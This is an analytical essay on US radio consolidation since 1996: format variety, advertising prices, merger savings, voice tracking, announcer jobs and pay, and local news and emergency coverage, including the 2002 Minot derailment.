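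These playlist studies help explain how a city can gain variety while cities become more alike. Suppose two towns each have two rock stations. In each town, the stations share six of their ten most-played songs, so listeners hear 14 different songs. The two towns have four songs in common, so the total across both is 24. A chain then buys all four stations and uses the same two ten-song lists in both towns, one of older rock and one of newer rock. The lists share two songs. Listeners in each town now hear 18 different songs instead of 14, but the total across both towns falls from 24 to 18.

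Stations in different towns do not compete for listeners, so a chain that owns them has no reason to make them different, and sharing a playlist saves work. Within a single town, the chain has increased listeners' choice of music. But a musician trying to get a first song on the air now has only one programmer to approach, where there used to be several.

Musicians' groups have mostly made this second kind of complaint. In *Radio Deregulation*, a report for the Future of Music Coalition, DiCola and Thomson (2002) accepted that the average number of formats per market had risen between 1996 and 2000, but objected that formats with different names often played the same songs. The largest overlap was 76 per cent, between the urban and rhythmic top 40 formats, which shared 38 of 50 songs. Another 18 pairs of formats overlapped by 18 to 58 per cent, according to Next TV's *FMC*, a news story about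 the report.

DiCola and Thomson also counted 561 cases of one company running two or more stations with the same format in the same market, and called them missed opportunities for variety. That number is less striking than it sounds, because large owners had thousands of pairs of stations that could have matched. In Berry and Waldfogel's 1997 data, 5.0 per cent of pairs with the same owner in the same city had the same format, slightly less than the 5.8 per cent for unrelated stations. Sweeting found that two rock stations under one owner also tend to play more different artists than two under separate owners. Format labels can therefore understate variety as well as overstate it. Hellman and Vilkko (2019), in *Is There Diversity on Popular Music Radio?*, likewise point out that stations with the same format may play distinctly different music.

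The coalition's second report has stronger evidence about minority tastes. DiCola (2006), in *False Premises, False Promises*, found that 15 formats made up 76 per cent of commercial programming. Companies at or above their local ownership cap concentrated on eight formats, while classical, jazz, bluegrass and folk came almost entirely from smaller groups. In theory, a large owner should turn to smaller audiences once it has covered the popular formats, but with at most eight stations in a big city, it may run out of licences first. The finding does not show that large owners dropped niche formats, because small owners may have supplied most of them before 1996 too.

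DiCola also reported that playlists of stations with the same owner and format could overlap by up to 97 per cent, and that the average overlap for large companies usually exceeded 50 per cent. This fits the example of the two towns.

The coalition describes itself as an advocacy organisation and submitted the 2002 report to the FCC to oppose looser ownership limits. It was still making that case in December 2025, when the musicFIRST Coalition and Future of Music Coalition (2025) asked the FCC to keep the caps on FM stations. Its reports mostly present counts and do not separate the effect of mergers from other changes. The industry has supported research too, as when the National Association of Broadcasters paid for the station database that Sweeting used.

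### Advertisers and listeners

Market power can lead a radio company to run more commercials or fewer. It can run more if listeners have no better alternative, but if it is advertisers who lack one, it can run fewer and charge more for each. Listeners may enjoy hearing fewer commercials.

The price of reaching a thousand listeners aged 18 to 49 rose from $6.20 in early 1996 to $11.20 in early 2001, an increase of 68 per cent after inflation. Brown and Williams (2002), in *Consolidation and Advertising Prices in Local Radio Markets*, estimated how much of this increase was due to mergers, using data from 214 markets. They compared each market with itself over time, allowing for changes in population and income. A 10 per cent rise in a market's concentration index was associated with a price rise of only about 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Local consolidation accounted for three or four percentage points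 of the 68 per cent increase, and economic growth for much of the rest.

Advertising prices were slightly lower where big national chains held more of the market. Brown and Williams suggest that the chains may have sold more time to national and regional advertisers and perhaps less to local businesses. The study's price data came from national and regional advertising agencies, so it did not show what local businesses paid.

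Jeziorski (2012), in *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets*, tried to estimate how mergers affected advertisers and listeners together, using data from 88 markets between 1996 and 2006. In the raw data, the amount of advertising rose by about 10 per cent and the price per listener by about 40 per cent, while people spent about 15 per cent less time listening. Jeziorski built a model of how listeners choose stations and how advertisers respond to prices, and used it to calculate what would have happened if every station had kept its 1996 owner and format.

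In this comparison, mergers reduced the amount of advertising by 11 per cent and raised its price by about 6 per cent. Advertisers lost $223 million a year, or 21 per cent of the benefit they got from radio advertising beyond what they paid for it. Most of the loss came from the same format changes that gave listeners more variety, because stations with different audiences compete less for the same advertisers. Advertisers lost about a third of this benefit in markets with fewer than 500,000 people and 17 per cent in markets with more than 2 million, because those in small markets were less able to resist higher prices.

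Listeners gained 0.3 per cent from greater variety and lost 0.1 per cent from changes in how stations scheduled advertising. The net gain of 0.2 per cent was worth about as much to them as hearing one minute less advertising a day. Listeners in medium-sized markets lost slightly. *Effects of Mergers in Two-Sided Markets* (Jeziorski, 2014), the published version of the study, gives the same overall percentages.

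The estimated price rise is not far from the one Brown and Williams found, although Jeziorski mistakenly reports that they found a 4 per cent fall. Jeziorski also cites Sweeting as evidence that mergers increased variety, but Sweeting found that merging stations became less alike without increasing total variety. Jeziorski estimated the amount of advertising from each station's revenue, ratings and likely prices.

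The 0.2 per cent gain for listeners provides almost no evidence about the effects of voice tracking. Jeziorski gave every station a quality score, which covers whatever attracts listeners apart from its format, its commercials and being on FM, so a popular breakfast host would raise the score and a dull recording would lower it. But Jeziorski left these scores unchanged when calculating what would have happened without mergers. If a chain had replaced a popular host with a recording and driven listeners away, the station would have had the same low score under its old owner in the calculation. The calculation would also have missed any improvement from hiring a better presenter in another city.

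The national decline in listening poses a similar problem. Jeziorski removed changes over time that affected all markets, such as the growth of the internet, to isolate the effect of mergers. If recorded shows made radio less appealing everywhere, the estimated effect of mergers would leave out that damage too.

The decline is not good evidence against voice tracking either, because DiCola found that listening across 155 markets peaked in 1989, seven years before the Act, and had fallen by 22 per cent since. Mergers did not reverse the decline. Sweeting reports that Berry and Waldfogel found in other work that the additional formats in large markets did not significantly increase listening.

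All these estimates use data that end in 2006 or earlier. Connoisseur Media et al. (2025), a group of broadcasters, told the FCC in December 2025 that competition from digital audio had made today's market entirely different. If they are right, stations now have less power over advertisers than they did in the years studied, and a merger would probably raise advertising prices by less.

### What mergers saved

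Radio companies rarely publish what individual stations cost to run, so *Estimation of cost synergies from mergers without cost data* (Jeziorski, 2011) infers the savings from the mergers that companies chose to make. The method starts with a guess at how much a company saves by running several stations together, then simulates how profitable different mergers would be. The guess is too high if many mergers that never happened look profitable, and too low if the mergers that did happen look unprofitable.

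The best-fitting estimate was a saving of about $500,000 a year per station, or 22 per cent. Most of it came from the first few stations a company added in a market. Mergers after 1996 saved an estimated $988 million a year in total, with a margin of error from about $240 million to $1.7 billion. *Estimation of cost efficiencies from mergers* (Jeziorski, 2014) later put the total at $1.2 billion, half from owning more stations and half from owning stations with the same format.

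These figures show the savings that would have made the mergers worthwhile to a well-informed buyer. Jeziorski found that buyers paid on average at least 43 per cent more than a station's expected profits seemed to justify, and thought anticipated savings might explain the difference. But overly optimistic buyers would also have overpaid, and the method would count their optimism as savings.

Presenters' pay was probably a modest part of the total. At Boise prices, replacing all five weekday presenters with recordings would have saved between $80,000 and $120,000 a year, well short of $500,000. Presenters cost more in bigger cities, so the share there could have been higher. The total also includes savings from shared offices and other staff. Jeziorski quotes a government careers handbook's example of eight stations run from one office, with a single newsroom supplying them all.

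The model also leaves out any savings from sharing between cities. Jeziorski acknowledges that this omission could be a problem for owners as large as Clear Channel, but including those savings would have made the model too complicated to estimate with the available data. The figures could therefore include the savings when a presenter records a second show for another station in the same city, but they were not designed to measure what a station in Boise saved by using a presenter in San Diego.

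Jeziorski concludes that the mergers were good for the economy overall, because the savings were much larger than the $223 million that advertisers lost. This calculation counts a dismissed presenter's salary as a gain to the company and subtracts nothing for the presenter, which is reasonable only if the presenter soon finds work that pays as well. It also assumes that the service was as good after the cuts as before, and the data on formats, ratings and revenue cannot show whether it was.

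To isolate the effect of voice tracking, researchers would need to know which shifts each station recorded and when it started. A chain that installed its network in some cities a year or two before others would be ideal, as long as the order did not depend on how the stations were doing. Researchers could then compare stations that had the same owner throughout. They could also study independent stations that began recording their own presenters without changing owners.

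## Radio jobs and pay after consolidation

The merger studies treat a dismissed presenter's salary only as a saving. *Employment and Wage Effects of Radio Consolidation* (DiCola, 2006) instead examines employment and pay among announcers, news reporters and broadcast technicians in American metropolitan areas from 1996 to 2003, using a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. It measures consolidation by the number of stations per owner. In a city with 30 stations, that number rises from 1.5 to 3 if the number of owners falls from 20 to 10. Employment and wages tended to be lower where the number of stations per owner rose.

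### Which jobs went, and whose pay lagged

The three occupations did not fare alike. FutureMusic's *Radio Consolidation Results In Big Job Losses*, a news summary of the study, lists these differences between more and less consolidated cities:

| Occupation | Jobs in more consolidated cities | Pay in more consolidated cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcers | No greater loss listed | Slower growth |
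| News reporters | Greater losses | Slower growth |
| Broadcast technicians | Greater losses | No slower growth listed |

Voice tracking replaced presenters, so it is odd that the other two occupations had greater job losses. One likely reason is that DiCola compared cities by how many stations each owner held locally, while voice tracking depended on what the owner held elsewhere. Suppose one city has twelve radio companies and another has four, and Clear Channel replaces three of its presenters in each with recordings from San Diego. Six people lose their jobs, but the comparison shows no difference between the cities. A count of jobs also leaves out reduced hours, since a presenter cut from five shifts a week to one still has a job. And the bureau's category included television announcers, whom radio mergers hardly affected.

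The result for pay is easier to explain because pay does depend on the number of local employers. A presenter who dislikes an offer can try nine other companies in a city with ten, but only two in a city with three. When there are only three, each company knows the presenter has few alternatives, which would hold down pay even if nobody recorded shows in advance. Even with slower pay growth, presenters in the consolidated cities may still have earned more in 2003 than in 1996.

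The job losses among reporters and technicians are consistent with a cluster saving money by sharing staff across its stations, which it can do whoever is on the air. So the clearest job losses in the study probably come from one company owning several stations in the same market rather than from voice tracking.

DiCola had no equivalent of Berry and Waldfogel's legal size bands to separate the effect of consolidation from that of a weak local economy, which might have both reduced radio jobs and made small owners quicker to sell. The study came from the Future of Music Coalition, which the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union with members in radio, called "CWA-backed" in *Report Documents Impact of Radio Consolidation on Jobs, Communities*. The study later became a chapter in an academic collection edited by Napoli (2007).

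### Announcers since 2004

The same government survey gives national counts of announcers for later years, although the occupation's name and scope have changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* defines radio and television announcers as people who talk on radio or television. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* narrows the definition to exclude broadcast news analysts. By May 2020 the bureau had renamed the group "broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys" and added work in "other communications media", which includes podcasting.

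| | Jobs | Median hourly pay | Median in 2025 prices | Mean hourly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2004 | 41,430 | $10.64 | about $18.10 | $15.22 |
| May 2005 | 41,090 | $11.60 | about $19.20 | $17.11 |
| May 2011 | 31,680 | $13.12 | about $18.70 | $19.47 |
| May 2023 | 25,070 | $21.58 | about $22.80 | $41.81 |
| May 2025 | 21,240 | $22.76 | $22.76 | about $37.85 |

The number of announcer jobs fell by 49 per cent between May 2004 and May 2025. It changed little from May 2004 to the count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, then fell by nearly a quarter by 2011. The most recent figure, from Wagedex's *Broadcast Announcers and Radio Disc Jockeys Salary*, which reprints the bureau's May 2025 data, is 15 per cent below the 2023 figure. The newer definition of the occupation covers more kinds of work than the old one, so the number of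 people who actually broadcast may have fallen more steeply.

Small changes in the series mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 24,580 jobs in May 2021, slightly fewer than in 2023, but the difference is well within the survey's margin of error. Each estimate also pools about three years of employers' answers, so a sudden round of layoffs shows up late and looks gradual. The survey excludes self-employed people. If a station dismisses a presenter and then buys the same person's recordings on a freelance basis, the job count falls by one even though the presenter is still on the air.

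After inflation, the median wage hardly changed between 2004 and 2011 and then rose by about a fifth. This rise could have happened without anyone getting a raise, because the median also goes up when low-paid workers lose their jobs. If five presenters earn $10, $12, $14, $20 and $30 an hour, the median is $14. If the two lowest paid lose their jobs, the median becomes $20, even though the other three earn the same as before. Automating evening and weekend shifts would have this effect if those shifts paid least.

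By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, about 44 per cent of these people worked outside radio stations in 2025. The bureau's *Broadcasting BLS statistics on Radio Day* (2025) reports that radio stations had about 52,680 employees in May 2024, of whom 13,710 were announcers and 7,510 sold advertising. Announcers were still the largest occupation in the industry. Those totals exclude satellite radio, streaming services and radio networks.

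The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of broadcast announcers to fall much more slowly than it has recently. Its *Announcers and DJs*, updated in August 2026, projects a fall from 21,800 in 2025 to 20,200 in 2035, or 8 per cent. (The widely displayed figure of 3 per cent includes party and club DJs, whose numbers the bureau expects to grow.) The bureau cites continuing consolidation and says that more stations may run without live presenters or with AI ones. The projected decline is less than 1 per cent a year, compared with nearly 3 per cent a year between 2011 and 2025. For the projection to be right, the decline has to slow just as a cheaper replacement for presenters becomes available. That is possible, since the shifts easiest to automate may already have gone, but the bureau does not give this reason.

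### Did the stars gain?

According to Rosen's superstar theory, cheap copying should widen the gap between top presenters' pay and everyone else's. The national figures show a wider gap. The mean wage, which a few very high earners can raise, was 43 per cent above the median in 2004, 94 per cent above it in 2023 and 66 per cent above it in 2025. A presenter at the 90th percentile earned 2.6 times the median in 2004 and 2.9 times in 2025.

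Much of this gap is between types of employer. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, announcers at radio and television stations earned an average of $27.16 an hour, while those at networks, streaming services and similar companies earned $81.87. The second group made up less than a quarter of all announcers but received about 46 per cent of their total pay. It includes people whose shows go out on many stations at once, whom Rosen would expect to earn more, but also television network announcers and others unconnected to voice tracking. The broader definition adopted by 2020 may have brought more of these other workers into the count.

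Early television offers a cleaner test. Felix Koenig's *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2023) uses census data to compare entertainers' pay in places that had a television station and places that did not yet have one. Stations at first made many of their shows locally, which gave local performers a far larger audience than any theatre could. The FCC stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952, so some places had to wait for a station for reasons unrelated to their entertainers. Where a station opened, pay rose most for the top stars, while entertainers below them did worse.

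This is good evidence that Rosen's mechanism is real, but the local stars benefited because television stations needed performers on site. Once videotape became available in 1956, a show could travel as easily as a radio recording did forty years later, and production moved to a few large centres. The new television stations also had to attract performers who could work elsewhere, whereas Geoff Alan's employer already owned the Boise station. DiCola's finding of slower pay growth for announcers fits Alan's weak bargaining position better than it fits a boom in star salaries, although comparing average pay between cities could miss a few people who did very well.

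### One reporter per newsroom

The bureau counted 1,830 reporters, analysts and journalists at radio stations in May 2024, roughly one for every eight stations in the country. This count leaves out some people who cover news for radio. The bureau puts networks and university-owned stations in other industries, and at small stations the announcer may also gather and read the news.

In the Radio Television Digital News Association's annual survey, the median radio newsroom had one full-time employee through much of the 2010s. That figure can stay the same for years while newsrooms close, because a station that dismisses its only reporter no longer has a newsroom to survey.

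RTDNA's *Radio salaries are on the rise … finally* (2025) reports that radio news salaries rose by 14.5 per cent. They had fallen by 2.5 per cent the year before and had lagged behind inflation for three years. The association credits part of the increase to better-paid staff who also write for the web. The figure needs some care, because such a large jump in one year, in an industry that was cutting costs, suggests that the survey sampled different people or that different people held the jobs.

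### What a recorded show was worth

Critics of voice tracking complained about pay as well as jobs. *Pitfalls of voice tracking*, a NextTV opinion column from around 2002, accused Clear Channel of dismissing many local presenters, depressing salaries across the industry and paying its voice-tracking announcers "far below market standards". In a 2006 statement that CWA published with DiCola's results, John S. Clark, then head of the broadcast technicians' union NABET-CWA, blamed prerecorded and automated programming for the loss of thousands of radio jobs. However, DiCola's study measured differences between cities and did not count how many jobs recordings had replaced.

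Whether the pay was low depends on whether you count hours of recording or hours of airtime. Spread over 260 weekdays, Boise's $4,000 to $6,000 a year works out at $15 to $23 for each hour of recording, well above the median announcer's $10.64 in 2004, so the company could say it paid its presenters properly. But each recording filled five hours of airtime, so a union could say the station was filling its schedule for $3 to $4.60 an hour, less than the minimum wage.

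(The hourly figure for recording is somewhat generous, because it leaves out time spent reading local notes and e-mails. A fairer comparison would also use pay in San Diego, where Alan worked, rather than the national median.)

Clear Channel's main responses, Randy Michaels's comparison with live orchestras and the higher ratings in Boise, did not address what a presenter should earn for a second or third city. The column responded to the ratings claim by saying that Clear Channel's KISS station in Chicago had given up voice tracking after listeners preferred a live competitor. Both accounts could be true, since a station in a huge city faces stronger rivals and can afford local presenters.

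### The overnight shift as training

Presenters traditionally learned the job at times when few people were listening. An overnight or weekend host could make mistakes, learn how to talk to callers and collect recordings to send to a bigger station. Owners automated these shifts first because they earned the least advertising revenue.

There is little evidence that this closed off a way into radio, and most of it is comments from people in the business. When the trade newsletter RBR (2006) covered DiCola's study, its editor largely accepted that mergers cut jobs, since doing the work with fewer people was one of their main benefits. But the editor added that "off-prime time training shifts are now mostly automated" and that this was why owners complained of a shortage of talent. The editor gave no count of those shifts.

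The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes a career that starts at a small station and advances by moving to a larger market. It also says that entry is very competitive and that candidates often audition many times. Both can be true if many people want to be on the radio but there are few places for them to get good at it. Recording shows may provide some practice, but a beginner who can redo every link never has to handle a caller or a computer failure live.

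A large chain ought to worry about this more than a small station does. A small station that trains a presenter will probably lose that person to a station in a bigger city, which the chain may own. But voice tracking also reduces how many new presenters the chain will need. Researchers would have to follow the careers of people who started in radio before and after their local stations automated the late shifts to find out which effect was stronger.

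### Cuts in 2020 and 2026

In January 2020 iHeartMedia, the former Clear Channel, dismissed hundreds of employees, including many presenters and programmers in smaller cities. It did not publish a total. The company presented the cuts as a reorganisation around technology, including artificial intelligence, with regional centres taking over work from local stations. The cuts came a few months after the company left bankruptcy and before the pandemic reduced advertising.

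iHeartMedia made another round of layoffs in June 2026. Coats (2026), in *iHeartMedia Layoffs Hit Programming Hard in Cost-Cutting Push*, reports that the layoffs affected markets across the country and were part of a plan to save $150 million. iHeartMedia had by then pledged not to use AI presenters, but a company can keep that pledge and still employ far fewer presenters.

The layoffs quickly led to an argument about ownership rules. The musicFIRST Coalition and the Future of Music Coalition told the FCC that letting companies buy more stations would not bring back popular local presenters, according to Radio Ink's *Are Layoffs Undercutting Radio's Consolidation Argument?*. They have a point, since the country's largest radio company cut staff despite its size. Broadcasters can reply that it might have cut more if it had been smaller. The layoffs alone cannot settle this, because nobody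 knows what the same stations would have done under other owners.

KCAL, a rock station in California's Inland Empire, dismissed its entire air staff around the beginning of August 2026. They included Daryl Norsell, who had worked there for 42 years and hosted the afternoon show for 36. In *This Iconic California Radio Station Just Fired All Its DJs*, Catlin (2026) describes the new format as a preselected run of records with no presenters, conversation or interviews. KCAL presenter John DeSantis called it "automated" and "humanless". Chief operating officer Kelly Sanders said the company had rebuilt the station around classic rock to broaden its appeal to listeners and advertisers.

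KCAL has no AI presenter, so its job losses don't belong on a list of jobs lost to AI. Paul Schafer's equipment could already play records without a host in 1956. The owner changed its view of whether presenters were worth paying for, and advertising, or competition from streaming services that play music without anyone talking, may have had more to do with that than any new machine.

### Recession, debt and lost advertising

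The timing of the national decline does not match the merger wave well. Most of the buying was over by 2000, yet the survey still showed more than 41,000 announcers in 2005. Almost half of the jobs lost between 2004 and 2025 were gone by May 2011, and those first years included the worst recession in decades. There may have been losses in the first years of voice tracking that the earlier figures do not show, but consolidation alone would not produce a sharp fall several years later.

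Falling revenue only partly explains why owners replaced presenters. Before the recession, stations could charge more for a slightly smaller audience. The average number of people listening at any moment fell by 6.6 per cent from autumn 1998 to autumn 2006, from about 19.7 million to 18.4 million, but the cost of radio advertising nearly doubled in the decade after the Act, as Radio World reported. Owners who replaced presenters in those years were mostly not responding to a collapse in income. By 2006, however, an analyst quoted by RBR was already describing falling spending by car companies, radio's largest advertisers, as a real problem.

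Streaming came too late to explain the first big drop. Spotify launched in the United States in July 2011, although iPods and online radio had already given people other ways to hear music. Streaming is a more plausible cause of the second half of the decline, when advertisers were also moving to the internet.

Debt made any fall in income more dangerous. In late 2006, Clear Channel agreed to the $26.7 billion buyout that left it deeply in debt, and put 448 stations in smaller markets up for sale, according to RBR (2006). The buyers offered $37.60 a share, compared with a peak of $95.50 in January 2000.

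Stations also often replace their presenters when they change format, whatever the owner thinks of voice tracking. This happened when Boise's classic rock station became KISS. Jeziorski found that about 14 per cent of stations changed their programming each year at the height of the merger wave.

Job losses might not divide neatly among falling revenue, debt and voice tracking, even with complete accounts from every station. A hypothetical station with $1 million in revenue, $850,000 in running costs and $100,000 in interest makes $50,000 a year. If revenue drops by 10 per cent, it loses $50,000 instead. Replacing three live presenters with recordings saves $60,000, enough to return it to profit. If either the revenue drop or the debt had been absent, the station would still have made $50,000. Without a chain's supply of cheap recordings, the owner would have had to cut something else or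 play music with no presenters at all. Three researchers who each studied one of these causes could all correctly conclude that it cost three people their jobs, so adding their results together would count nine lost jobs instead of three.

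## Local news and emergency coverage: broadcast records and case reports

To find out what listeners lost when stations cut staff, researchers have to examine what the stations broadcast, or what happened when a town urgently needed local radio. Counting lost jobs isn't enough, because the effect on listeners depends on which jobs were cut. A station may sound much the same after dismissing an overnight presenter who only introduced records, but it may stop covering the town council after dismissing its only reporter.

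### Ways to measure local service

The number of minutes of local news a station airs is the measure closest to what most people mean by local service. But someone has to record the station and time every story, and the total doesn't distinguish stories the station's own reporter found from those an announcer read out of the newspaper.

Counting the programmes that a station makes in its own town is easier, but it can also mislead. A local talk show may spend three hours on national politics. Geoff Alan's Boise show included Boise concerts, although it came from San Diego.

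Separate owners are easy to count, and the FCC has long used their number as a proxy for the number of viewpoints on the air. Terry (2012), in *The Use of Social Science Evidence by the Federal Communications Commission*, reviewed 1,039 of the agency's ownership decisions and found very little evidence for that assumption.

Researchers can also ask whether anyone is in the building. For most hours of the year the answer makes no difference to listeners.

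In 2011 the FCC published a study it had commissioned from Joel Waldfogel, one of the economists who had earlier counted formats. Waldfogel found that markets where large groups owned more of the commercial news stations had fewer news stations and less variety of news than other markets of the same size. The study's peer reviewer, Catherine Tyler Mooney, noticed that one of its tables also linked local ownership to more news stations, a result the text did not discuss. Mooney added that ideal data would cover the amount and quality of each station's news.

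### Nine stations in Wisconsin

Terry bid to collect this kind of data for the FCC, never received a reply, and did the work anyway. Over ten weekdays in August 2010, Terry recorded the local programmes and scheduled newscasts of nine news and talk stations between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The table shows each station's output per weekday.

| City | Station | Owner | Hours of local talk or long news programmes | Local newscasts | Network newscasts |
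| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milwaukee | WTMJ | Journal, which also owned a local newspaper and TV station | 14 | 22 | 0 |
| Milwaukee | WISN | Clear Channel | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Milwaukee | WMCS | Milwaukee Radio | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Madison | WTDY | Mid-West Family | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| Madison | WIBA | Clear Channel | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Madison | WXXM | Clear Channel | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Eau Claire | WAYY | Maverick Media | 3 | 6 | 12 |
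| Eau Claire | WMEQ | Clear Channel | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Eau Claire | WOGO | Stewards of Sound | 1 | 3 | 12 |

(The hours of talk must include some time outside the recordings, since WTMJ's come to 14.)

Terry concluded that smaller and more local owners produced more local content. In each city, the station with the most local content belonged to a competitor of Clear Channel. But in Madison the whole difference between WTDY and WIBA was six newscasts a day, and WMCS, which Terry classed as locally owned, produced no newscasts. Nine stations in one state are a small sample. Without recordings from before 1996, nobody can tell whether Clear Channel had cut local news or bought stations that never had much.

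The competitors were smaller than Clear Channel nationally, but not within these cities. Mid-West Family owned seven stations in Madison to Clear Channel's six, and in Eau Claire both Maverick and Clear Channel owned six. The number of stations each company owned locally therefore can't explain why their output differed. If ownership mattered, it was because of the company's national size or the way it ran its stations.

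WIBA carried conservative talk shows and WXXM carried liberal ones, but a single newsroom produced the news for both, often with the same recorded audio. Counted separately, the stations aired 36 local newscasts a day, but much of the news was the same on both.

Supporters of consolidation had expected sharing to help small towns most, because big-city stations could pass on programmes that a small station could not afford to make. Clear Channel did share managers, presenters and news staff between Milwaukee and Madison, but Terry found no sign of this in Eau Claire, the smallest of the three cities. WMEQ ran national talk shows and network news, and its only local material was recorded weather forecasts. Eau Claire had three news stations by format, but together they produced four hours of local talk and nine local newscasts a day.

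### Did sharing costs keep weak stations on the air?

Owners can argue that a station without local news is better than no station at all. Lowry Mays of Clear Channel told the Senate Commerce Committee that profits had fallen by half at AM stations and by a third at FM stations in 1989 and 1990, and that many stations had cut local news to survive. In his account, deregulation let owners share costs and spend the savings on better programmes and presenters. He said voice tracking brought big-city presenters to markets that could not afford them, mostly overnight or at weekends. *No Competition* (Prindle, 2003), an article critical of consolidation, records the same defence.

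The claim about nights and weekends does not hold for Boise, where every weekday presenter was in another city. The rest of the argument is plausible, but supporting it requires the number of stations that would otherwise have closed, which Mays did not supply.

Suppose a station costs $340,000 a year to run with live presenters and $280,000 with recordings. If it takes in $300,000, the recordings turn a loss into a profit and may well save it. If it takes in $400,000, it would have survived anyway, and the recordings add $60,000 to the owner's profit. In either case, the owner can truthfully say that voice tracking improved the station's finances.

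A station that loses money may also be sold instead of closing. Robert Short could not compete with the big groups in Syracuse and sold his station, for millions of dollars according to Mays. The number of stations was not falling either. Senator John Ensign, who supported deregulation, said at the same hearing that 720 new stations had gone on the air since the 1996 Act. If anything, mergers had kept other stations from opening.

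The claim that sharing rescued stations in the late 1990s is mostly unproven. It is more convincing for the years of falling revenue after 2008, but even then a rescued station keeps only the programming that its owner still pays for. In Eau Claire, WAYY and WMEQ had the same number of sister stations in town, and WAYY made three hours of local programmes and six local newscasts a day, so at least one owner there could afford some local news.

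### The Minot derailment

At about 1:37 a.m. on Friday 18 January 2002, a freight train derailed half a mile west of Minot, a North Dakota city of about 35,000 people. The official account is *Derailment of Canadian Pacific Railway Freight Train 292-16* (2004), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five tank cars broke apart and released about 146,700 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, a liquid carried under pressure that becomes a poisonous gas when it escapes. The cloud rose about 300 feet and spread five miles downwind, over an area with 11,600 people. One man died, 11 people suffered serious injuries and 322 had minor ones.

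People were safer indoors than trying to drive away. Within four minutes, emergency operators were telling callers to stay at home and close their windows. Harold Haugstad, the city's fire chief, later told state legislators that at 1:55 dispatchers received a general order to keep people indoors (North Dakota Legislative Council minutes, 2003).

The operators could advise only the people who rang them. To reach everyone else, the police called KCJB, the AM station designated for emergency broadcasts. One person was working there, but nobody answered. KMOT, the designated television station, had no overnight crew, so the police had to ring its news director at home. Sirens, a cable television interruption and an announcement to radio stations did not come until 2:38, an hour after the derailment and 43 minutes after the order.

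Many people would have missed a broadcast even if it had come earlier. The train had knocked down power lines and cut off electricity to 2,820 homes and businesses. Residents of the neighbourhood nearest the tracks, which lay outside the city limits, could not hear the sirens, and only a few got news from battery radios or by phone.

The man who died lived in that neighbourhood. He and his wife tried to escape in their truck, but hit a house and got out into the gas. A neighbour reported him lying on the ground at 2:06. The NTSB could not establish whether the couple had heard any warning. To save him, a station would have had to broadcast a warning in less than half an hour, and he would have needed a radio that worked without mains power. It is therefore unfair to blame his death on an empty studio. The NTSB blamed the derailment on the railway's poor inspection and maintenance, and none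 of its 15 findings concerns radio staffing.

Clear Channel owned six stations in Minot, including KCJB. At the Senate hearing, Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota said that these were all the commercial stations in the city, and newspapers repeated the claim. A 2007 Slate column corrected it, noting that a Christian broadcaster ran two more for profit. Minot also had a public station, but it had no staff in the city and all its programmes came from Fargo, 269 miles away.

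Clear Channel had bought its six stations from two owners in 2000, so it had not replaced six independent broadcasters. Mays told the senators that the stations had offered three formats before the purchase and six afterwards. An increase like this counts as greater variety in merger studies, but the added formats did not help get a warning on the air.

### Why no alert went out

The Emergency Alert System can work with nobody in the studio. An official sends a coded message, and a receiver at the designated station interrupts whatever is playing. Other stations' receivers pick up the code and can pass it on. In Minot, both the alert system and the telephone failed, and Clear Channel has given several explanations.

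Mays told the Senate hearing that the police had called the wrong number and did not understand the alert system, and that listeners' calls then jammed the station's lines. Two weeks later, in a letter to Dorgan quoted by Slate, he added that a government contractor had installed the equipment incorrectly and that the police had changed their frequency without telling the station. Steve Davis, the company's head of radio engineering, said in a speech excerpted in Radio World's *Minot* (2006) that the police had never installed their equipment. Jay Meyers, the executive who had been responsible for Minot, agreed in a letter published as RBR's *The truth about Minot* (2007). He added that the police had out-of-date phone numbers and ended up calling the switchboard, which he said no company answers after midnight.

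These accounts contradict each other. If the police never installed the equipment, a contractor could not have installed it badly, and a change of frequency would have made little difference.

The police accepted part of the blame. Captain Jeff Balentine told the legislators that the alert system had "failed miserably". In The Nation's *Anyone Listening?*, a police lieutenant said that the station's receiver was on the wrong frequency and that the police unit needed reprogramming. Another lieutenant, Fred Debowey, said in an interview for Radio World's *Reconsidering Minot and EAS* that the police could have asked the National Weather Service to send the alert over a hotline, but nobody had told them they could.

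Critics of media consolidation made Minot their standard example. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg opened his book *Fighting for Air* with it, and a 2004 Cornell University study used it to argue that Clear Channel's cost-cutting had undermined public safety. One person was in the studio, contrary to the popular account of a computer running an empty building, and this makes the lack of an early warning harder to explain. Klinenberg pointed out to Slate that the company has never explained why none of its six stations gave one when somebody was there. If frightened listeners had jammed the phone lines, that person presumably had reason to think something was wrong. Dorgan guessed that it was a maintenance worker who did not take calls, in which case nobody on duty was able to handle the emergency.

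Afterwards the police collected the phone numbers of key staff at every station in the area and upgraded their equipment so that dispatchers could break into broadcasts directly. They also bought a system that phones large numbers of homes. Haugstad warned that such systems did not reach mobile phones and might not reach cordless ones in a power cut, so Minot still needed its radio stations.

### Emergencies that went better

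In October 2005 an exploding tank car near Texarkana, Arkansas, forced the evacuation of 2,000 homes at about 5 a.m. Officials did not use the alert system, but the local Clear Channel station, KKYR, had staff in the building around the clock and was broadcasting live with information from the police within 15 minutes of the first reports. Radio World compares this with a 2004 chlorine leak at Macdona, Texas, where no alert went out either. Two San Antonio stations, one owned by Clear Channel, covered that leak after hearing about it on police radio.

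Since Clear Channel owned stations in all these places, the company's size can't fully explain the failure in Minot. The stations that did well had people on duty who could find out what was happening and go on the air. The Radio World article blames poor communication between stations and officials rather than deregulation. The two are partly connected, because an owner decides whether anyone is at the station for officials to talk to. Much of the evidence comes from the stations' own employees.

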